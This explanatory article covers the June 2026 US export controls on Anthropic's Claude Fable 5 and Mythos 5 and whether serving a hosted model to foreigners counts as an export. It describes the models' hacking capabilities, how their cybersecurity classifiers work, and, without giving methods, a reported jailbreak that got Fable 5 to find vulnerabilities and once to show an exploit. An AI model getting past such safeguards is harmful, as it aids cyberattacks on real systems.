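# Export controls on frontier AI models over jailbreaks and cyber misuse

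## What the United States restricted in June 2026

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a government license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the requirement in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The requirement covered every country and foreign people inside the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to the copy of the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so that night it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

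The controls lasted 18 days. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called their practical effect a global kill switch and noted that no government had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company had claimed to get past the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), called the finding narrow, objected that Lutnick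 had given no specifics, and described the order as a misunderstanding.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which stops contractors from using its AI in military work (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). That history added to suspicion about the motive for the June order, but it doesn't affect whether the technical concern was sound.

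### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A trained AI model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has those numbers and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, so users reach them over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A programmer in Canada who asks Fable 5 to fix a bug sends text to a data center and gets text back. Because she never has a copy of the model, Anthropic could cut off her access within hours.

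The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, and neither the developer nor any government can switch off the downloaded copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

Hosting also lets a provider put filters between the user and the model. One such filter, a safety classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges potentially harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's cybersecurity classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of attacks on a piece of software, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security holes, which defenders make as well as attackers. They also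 block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, even though this annoys people with legitimate work to do.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for only one task, such as getting the model to search for security holes by presenting the request as an ordinary code review. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, so that one technique would get the model to find holes, write attacks and move through a victim's network. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. If that is right, a regulator can learn little from the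 mere discovery of a jailbreak, and needs to know how much it unlocks and whether the same help is available elsewhere.

### What a license requirement does

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have mainly commercial uses but may also have military ones. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out its detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

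Most dual-use trade needs no license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether an item needs one depends on its technical characteristics, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The National Law Review defines a license as an official authorization to export something that cannot move freely without approval. A license requirement therefore has the effect of a ban until the government grants a license, even though it is not formally a ban. Lutnick's license requirement applied "until further notice".

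The order applied inside the United States because of how export law defines an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company "exports" technology or source code when it releases either to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, a company makes a deemed export when it lets an engineer on a work visa read controlled source code in San Francisco. The legal term "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents and protected people such as refugees. Anthropic's public statement used the looser phrase "foreign national", which ordinarily includes green-card holders. Under either term, the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

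New export controls normally go through public rulemaking. BIS can skip that step by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specified exports now need a license. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick sent one to Anthropic, citing powers over emerging technologies and over exports at risk of reaching foreign military intelligence. Lawyers dispute whether those powers extend to a model that never leaves its servers.

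### Why Mythos-class models were sensitive

Concern about these models began two months before the order, on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

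Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model sounding formidable, so outside tests are stronger evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had ever succeeded. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small,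 weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and declined to say how it would perform against good defenses.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. It separates two skills that a cyberattack needs: discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of it. The paper combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on discovery is less clear. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many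 of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for the June order because the bypass that Amazon researchers reported mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws, and only once to show how to exploit one.

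The government was concerned about who had access to Mythos well before June. In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed extending access to roughly 70 more organizations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

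Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on June 9. They share the same underlying model, which is modestly stronger at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but differ in their safeguards and who may use them.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | On: an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests | Lifted |
| Intended users at launch | General public | Project Glasswing partners |
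| June 26 exemption | None | More than 100 US institutions, and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| Access on July 1 | General public worldwide | A set of US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed in effect identically to Mythos 5. The public was therefore using a Mythos-class model, and only a filter restricted access to its most dangerous skills. In early reporting, an official told Axios about a jailbreak of "Mythos", but other accounts name Fable 5. Fable 5 is more plausible because Mythos 5's approved users had no cybersecurity classifiers to get past.

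### From June 2 to July 1, 2026

The whole episode took a month.

- June 2: President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the arrangement voluntary and authorizes no mandatory licensing.
- June 9: Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners.
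- June 12: Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and disabled both models for all users.
- June 23: Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had been using Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.
- June 26: In a second letter Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
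- June 30: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic had added a classifier against the reported bypass and made commitments to the government.
- July 1: Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a widely used legal summary, places the June 26 exemption "one week" after the first letter, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

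Two weeks after the controls ended, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, defended them before Congress. He said they were based on national security concerns and were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

### The two disputed questions

The argument that a control like this one reduces the risk of cyberattacks is mostly that it gives defenders time to prepare. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which the official thought might happen within a few weeks. The opposing argument depends on marginal uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. If that help is small, withdrawing the model hinders attackers little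 and deprives defenders of a tool they were using. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position within two days of the shutdown. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

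The other question is whether such controls mainly cause displacement, the movement of users, developers or releases to models and places that a control does not reach. Foreign businesses and governments lost access to Fable 5 without warning, and Washington cannot switch off an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without their own frontier developer keep open-weight models as a hedge, but warn that this hedge is also exposed to political risk. Large-scale displacement could undercut the control's purpose, because people can run downloaded weights without a provider's classifiers. Whether the June order displaced enough people or releases to have this effect is an empirical question.

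## How a private letter creates a license requirement

An is-informed letter binds a company from the moment it arrives, and BIS has to tell nobody except the recipient. Outsiders could check what Lutnick had written to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, four days after he sent it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### The June 12 letter

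Lutnick signed the letter himself, although BIS runs the licensing system. He named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not define a class of models by size or ability, so the license requirement would not have applied to a rival model with the same abilities. In the text News Times reprinted from Bloomberg, he told Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person.

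HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists four kinds of transaction that require a license: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. These categories come from trade in goods and documents, and lawyers disagree about whether answering a foreign user's prompt falls into any of them.

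The law behind the requirement provided no grace period. Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firms HSF Kramer (*License to model*, 2026) and Spencer Fane (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

Anthropic had to apply for a license through SNAP-R, the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and mention the letter in a field for additional information. Under one of the regulations Lutnick cited, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, applicants must disclose everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of denial. That procedure suits a firm with one suspicious buyer, but Anthropic had described its model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and would have had no military information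 about nearly all of its foreign customers. Congress attached no presumption of denial to Lutnick's other legal ground, so it is unclear which standard BIS would have applied.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. BIS had been making such threats more credible. Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that its monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also cited a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for illegally exporting chip-design software.

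The requirement had no expiry date either, and was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. In the June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind it, how long a decision would take and who would make it. He later eased the controls by removing the license requirement instead of granting licenses under it. Semafor quoted him as writing on June 26 that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, whom he listed in an annex. On June 30 he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

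In the June 12 letter, Lutnick stated the risk that the regulation requires him to find, but not the facts that led him to find it. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he feared use by foreign military intelligence, and both can be right. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

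### The power over emerging technologies

Lutnick's first legal ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA. In the text on FindLaw, Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to control certain emerging and foundational technologies and let him use interim controls, for example "by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore foresaw and approved of private letters.

But it approved them only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under subsection (a), the President leads a standing process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify technologies that are essential to national security and fall outside several categories the government already controls. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control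 would slow its spread abroad. The process must also include public notice and comment. When the law was new, Akin's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described this as an interagency, "regular order" process.

There is no public sign that the agencies identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in this way. Anthropic released the models on June 9 and Lutnick wrote on June 12, which left no time for public comment. Kessler later told Congress that the controls had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The four House members had asked Lutnick about this, citing subsection (b)(2)(B) for the process, but that paragraph concerns how strict a control should be. The notice-and-comment requirement is in (a)(2)(C).

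The record gives little support to any argument by Commerce that the agencies had identified artificial intelligence, or some part of it, earlier. Commerce requested public comments in January 2019 on which technologies count as emerging and in August 2020 on which count as foundational, but asking which technologies might qualify is different from deciding that one does. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* recounts that a congressional commission criticized Commerce for its long inaction after those requests. BIS later published controls on a few specific technologies, including software for designing advanced chips.

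Congress offered the Secretary interim controls or published regulations as two ways to control technology that the agencies have already identified. He may therefore act without publishing a regulation, but nothing in the sentence lets him act before the identification. A second reply would be that "interim" controls are the ones he imposes while the identification is still under way, but that reading doesn't fit the sentence, though it is a natural guess at what the word means.

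This ground requires a public comment period, and the public record shows none. Commerce may have held classified deliberations, but a comment period would appear in the public record.

An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. HealSecurity claims only that Commerce had never used it against a commercially available AI model. This narrower claim is safer, given the published controls on chip-design software.

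### The power over military-intelligence risk

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which does not require a technology to be identified beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in January 2021 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. They depend on who will use an item and for what, so BIS can apply them to an item that is not on any list of controlled goods, as long as it is "subject to the EAR".

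Under paragraph (b), BIS may inform a company individually that "specific exports" need a license because of an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two country groups, which include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

BIS can rely on either a military-intelligence end use or a military-intelligence end user. The definition of an end use is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing items on particular military control lists in support of an intelligence organization. An end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard, and the regulation lists examples including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. If GRU officers used Fable 5 to search a power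 company's software for security holes, BIS would not have to show that the software was a military item, because the GRU is a military-intelligence end user. Lutnick's failure to name an end use is therefore less damaging than it first appears.

The harder problem is geography. Canada and Japan are not on the list, yet a programmer in Toronto lost access along with everyone else.

Commerce's best argument rests on the word "diversion". Paragraph (b) requires the danger to lie in the listed countries, but does not expressly confine the license requirement to them. A requirement for only ten countries would have been easy to evade. A GRU officer could open an account with a false name or through a front company in a friendly country, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, let alone which worked for foreign military intelligence. The regulation also covers Russian or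 Chinese military-intelligence organizations "wherever located", so it already reaches some activity outside the listed countries.

That argument would apply to almost any online service, since almost all have users whose identity they can't confirm. If the possibility of a false name is enough, BIS could require a worldwide license for most of them, and the list of countries would have no function. The paragraph also refers to "specific exports", but Lutnick made a single finding covering every foreign person, including hospitals, allied governments and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The license requirement also did not cover Americans, and an officer who can pose as a Canadian could pose as an American instead.

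Mayer Brown's middle position seems right. Given what the models could reportedly do, the firm finds a factual basis in the public record for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it says that using this worry to justify a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is "without precedent". The June 26 letter suggests that a narrower control was possible after closer review. By then Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", as Axios reported, and was willing to exempt the foreign employees of approved organizations.

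Neither of Lutnick's two grounds supports the whole June 12 requirement on its own. Section 4817 contains no list of target countries, so it could support a worldwide requirement, though the Secretary must consider country lists and likely users when deciding how strict a control will be. But it applies only to technology that the agencies have identified. Section 744.22 requires no identification, but it addresses military intelligence in particular countries. To defend the whole requirement, Commerce would need to combine the reach of Section 4817 with the speed of Section 744.22, and it is unclear whether a court could review that combination at all.

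### Earlier letters about chips

BIS had sent is-informed letters for years, mostly about semiconductors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how BIS fairly regularly used them to require licenses for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. BIS keeps these letters private and often follows them with a broader public restriction.

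In the best-known case, the chip designer Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that the government now required a license to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. On October 7, 2022, BIS published a rule for the whole industry that added advanced chips, computers containing them and certain manufacturing equipment to the list of controlled items (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia's competitors could then check whether their own chips exceeded the rule's technical limits.

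Lutnick's letter to Anthropic used the same procedure to impose a much broader requirement. Nvidia had to stop shipping two products to two countries, and chipmakers generally know where their shipments are going. Anthropic had to cut off existing users it couldn't identify, in every country including the United States. A public rule followed soon after Nvidia's letter, but Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic requirement after 18 days, before BIS had published any general rule on frontier models.

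The chip letters are therefore a good precedent for BIS's power to act privately and quickly, but a poor one for the scope of its June order. Just Security reaches much the same conclusion, describing the tool as familiar but the order as unusually broad.

### Kessler's testimony in July

On July 14 Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to defend BIS's budget. His prepared statement covered chip smuggling, tariffs and Chinese software in cars but did not mention Anthropic, which committee members brought up.

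Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards before Lutnick wrote his letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. According to S&P Global, he said "It wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said risk assessment was handled elsewhere in the Commerce Department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

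On this account, CAISI judges the danger and BIS issues the order. This division is sensible because a licensing bureau has little reason to employ people who can test jailbreaks. But it means the reasoning behind the order depends on a CAISI assessment, and the House members had already asked in June for the technical evaluations and the names of the people who prepared them.

Kessler also explained why no other department had to agree. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but for is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". If Anthropic had applied to serve a single customer in Canada, those three departments could have reviewed the application, but none of them had to approve the decision to require a license.

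His answer is adequate for section 744.22(b), which mentions only BIS. But Lutnick had also cited section 4817, which the answer does not address. In that section, Congress made an interagency process the condition for using the power.

Members of both parties objected. Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. BIS was asking for $301 million for its enforcement unit, up from $122 million.

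Kessler told Self that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But Swift reported that when a member asked whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen." These views are compatible, but developers could not tell from them what the rules would contain or when they would arrive.

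### Speed and secrecy, without published criteria

One argument for using a letter is speed. A rule that goes through notice and comment takes months, and Rozenshtein notes that BIS uses is-informed letters to avoid that delay. If someone has found a working way around a model's cyber safeguards, the people most likely to exploit it can do so before the comment period closes. A letter is also easy to change. Lutnick narrowed the requirement after two weeks and withdrew it four days later, without further rulemaking.

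Agencies normally explain their rules, but secrecy is also a reasonable concern here, because a detailed public explanation of a bypass that still works could teach people how to reproduce it. Security researchers similarly report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish.

But that custom depends on telling the vendor everything, and Anthropic said it had not received the details in writing. Reuters reported that its technical staff met officials almost daily after the letter, so they may have learned more in conversation. Although the letter was private, Anthropic announced the shutdown that same night and disclosed that the government was worried about a jailbreak. The main thing the public did not learn was the government's reasoning. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* on June 18 that the government had still offered no official explanation.

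The lack of criteria is a more serious problem than the secrecy. President Trump's executive order of June 2 gave several departments 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ten days into that period. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) concludes that the test was almost certainly not ready, and that the letter was therefore somewhat inconsistent with the administration's own plan for setting such thresholds. Even a finished test would have been classified, so it would not by itself have shown the public where the threshold was.

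The private letter fell short of a policy Congress wrote into ECRA. According to the U.S. Code, effective export controls require people inside and outside the government to understand clearly which items are covered. After June 12, a competing developer knew that two of Anthropic's models needed a license but could not tell whether its own might be next.

Acting against one company at a time also makes it hard to rule out bad motives. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no apparent plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security noted that some observers suspected the administration of targeting Anthropic, because of the company's existing dispute with the Pentagon. Those suspicions may be wrong, but if Commerce had published a standard, outsiders could have tested them by checking whether other models met it.

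The lack of other options is partly to blame. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials use blunt emergency tools because the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies. This explains the first few days well, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving the criteria unpublished for the rest of the 18 days.

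### Control-list entries: 4E091 and 0Y521

BIS can also control an item by publishing a description of it. Each entry on its control list describes a kind of item and has a five-character code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Any exporter can check its own product against the entry.

Some secondary accounts wrongly claim that Lutnick's letter rested on one of these entries, ECCN 4E091. The two substantive grounds he gave were section 4817(b)(1) and section 744.22(b). BIS created 4E091 in January 2025, under the Biden administration, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that contained it. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy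 of not enforcing it. Either way, the entry was a poor basis for an order in June 2026, and it covered weights, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models.

Mayer Brown points to a different entry, 0Y521, as a way for BIS to replace private letters with a common standard. The entry is a temporary category for items that no existing entry covers. Under the EAR, BIS can place an item there, with the agreement of the Departments of Defense and State, if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies the control. BIS publishes the description, and exporters then need a license for every country except Canada. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the classification, which it can do twice.

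This route can be fast. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images and other geographic data. The control took effect on the day it was published, and BIS took public comments afterward. An entry for frontier models could work the same way, and BIS could describe the dangerous capability without revealing anything about a particular jailbreak. Two other departments would have to agree before BIS added the entry, and every developer whose model met the description would then need a license.

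The description of the controlled models would be hard to write. 4E091 used the amount of computing in training because it is easy to count, but it is a crude guide to whether a model can break into a network. A description based on cyber skill would need an agreed test and a threshold, which the administration was still working on in June. It would also have to address safeguards, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and Commerce's complaint was about how well Fable's filters held. A published entry also would not settle whether a foreign customer who sends prompts to a hosted model receives an export.

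## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Suppose an engineer in Toronto pastes a faulty program into Fable 5, which runs on a server in Virginia, and the model sends back corrected code. Lutnick's letter required a license for this exchange because the engineer is a foreign person. But both legal grounds he cited are powers over exports and similar transfers, so the requirement is valid only if Anthropic exports something when it answers her.

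Rozenshtein says Commerce might claim to control three things: the model's weights, the content of its answers, and access to the running model. A control on weights would affect hardly anyone outside Anthropic, and a control on dangerous answers would affect a small share of prompts. Only a control on access would affect every foreign user, as the June order did.

### The weights

Under the EAR, a company exports an item when it ships or transmits it out of the United States. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic emailed Fable's weights to Toronto, it would clearly be exporting them, but an engineer who uses the hosted model doesn't receive the weights.

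Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to answer with an argument about distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that if enough prompts can reproduce a model abroad, access to the model amounts to a slow export of it.

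This argument is not enough to show that using a hosted model counts as an export. Distillation produces a different model, with different weights, that imitates some of the original's behavior. It also takes far more than one request for a bug fix, so the risk of it might justify limits on bulk use but not a ban on every foreign user. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. If BIS disregards possible extraction there, it is hard to see why it should count possible distillation as a release.

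For export controls, the server's location matters more than the user's. If Anthropic ran its model in a Montreal data center, it would first have to send a copy of the weights to Canada. That transfer would be an export even if only Americans used the copy.

### The answer

The forty lines of code leave the United States, and code is software, so Anthropic has arguably exported something. Most exports of this kind, such as emailing a spreadsheet to Canada, need no license. The need for a license depends on whether the content is controlled.

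Under the statute, as Mayer Brown quotes it, technology includes "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. Mayer Brown objects that the EAR use the word "required" instead of "necessary".

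BIS defines technology as information "necessary" for an item, but many entries on its control list cover only the technology "required" for one, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance or function. The second test is stricter. For example, a general lesson in networking may be necessary to write a hacking tool, but it isn't peculiarly responsible for the tool's ability to hack.

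The engineer's bug fix fails both tests, assuming her payments program is not a controlled item. An answer that taught a foreign user to build "intrusion software" might pass, because the control list includes technology for developing such software. However, BIS excludes information that people exchange to report or fix a vulnerability. Whether an answer is controlled could therefore depend on what the user meant to do with it, which a provider often can't tell from the prompt.

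Commerce could prove a release more easily on this theory, because the user receives the answer. But Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or name any controlled item they might help someone build. He restricted the models themselves, and most of what they write is unrelated to hacking. The answers he was worried about also did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

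Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would therefore have to defend a ban on all access as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the controlled answers. The legal question would then depend on the technical question of how well the filters worked. Mayer Brown's narrower reading of the letter is similar, with BIS trying to address the models' offensive abilities, not to claim authority over AI models in general.

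### Access to the running model

Under the broadest theory, Anthropic "releases" a model by letting a foreign person use it. BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of either. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. The Toronto engineer can't see the model's weights, architecture or source code at all.

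Commerce's best argument is that export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. A Russian intelligence officer who wants to find vulnerabilities in a power company's software doesn't need a copy of the weights if he can prompt the model. It would be strange if BIS could stop him from buying a hacking program but not from using a hosted model for the same purpose.

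This is a good reason to give BIS power over access, but it doesn't show that BIS already has it. In ECRA, Congress defined an export as shipping or transmitting an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Under either part, the recipient has to get the item or learn something about how it works. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR do list "models" as an example of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996, alongside blueprints and diagrams.

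The government has other powers that cover services directly. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain "cloud-based services", though under a different statute with its own limits. The EAR also restrict the services that Americans may perform for military-intelligence organizations in certain countries, even when those Americans export nothing. That restriction would fit the case of the Russian officer but not that of an engineer at a Canadian payments company, and it was not one of Lutnick's two grounds.

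### A foreign employee inside the provider

Suppose the engineer is a Canadian citizen on a work visa at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. No item crosses a border, so the rules on deemed exports apply, and they cover only technology and source code. Under the regulation, as quoted in Harvard Law Review, a release to her counts as an export to her "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", in this case Canada.

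A foreign employee of Anthropic who uses Fable through the same chat window as a customer learns no more about the model than the customer does, so Commerce has the same difficulty showing a release. If her job involves Anthropic's training code, Anthropic is giving her source code, which is a deemed export.

Access to the weights is a slightly harder case, but according to the Harvard Law Review it is probably a release of technology. BIS classified weights as technology in January 2025, when it put them in entry 4E091 (the E marks technology, and software gets a D). One could object that weights resemble object code, because they are numbers for a machine to execute and no person can read them. If BIS accepted that comparison, giving weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco would not be a deemed export.

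Commerce therefore has a stronger legal case against some of Anthropic's own engineers than against anonymous users abroad, although Lutnick's stated worry about foreign military intelligence applies much more to the anonymous users. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem and would, over time, make foreign talent hard to recruit. Lutnick's June 26 exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff partly addressed these concerns, but only for Mythos 5.

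### BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing

Companies can ask BIS how its rules apply to their business, and BIS publishes some of its replies as advisory opinions. It published three about cloud computing.

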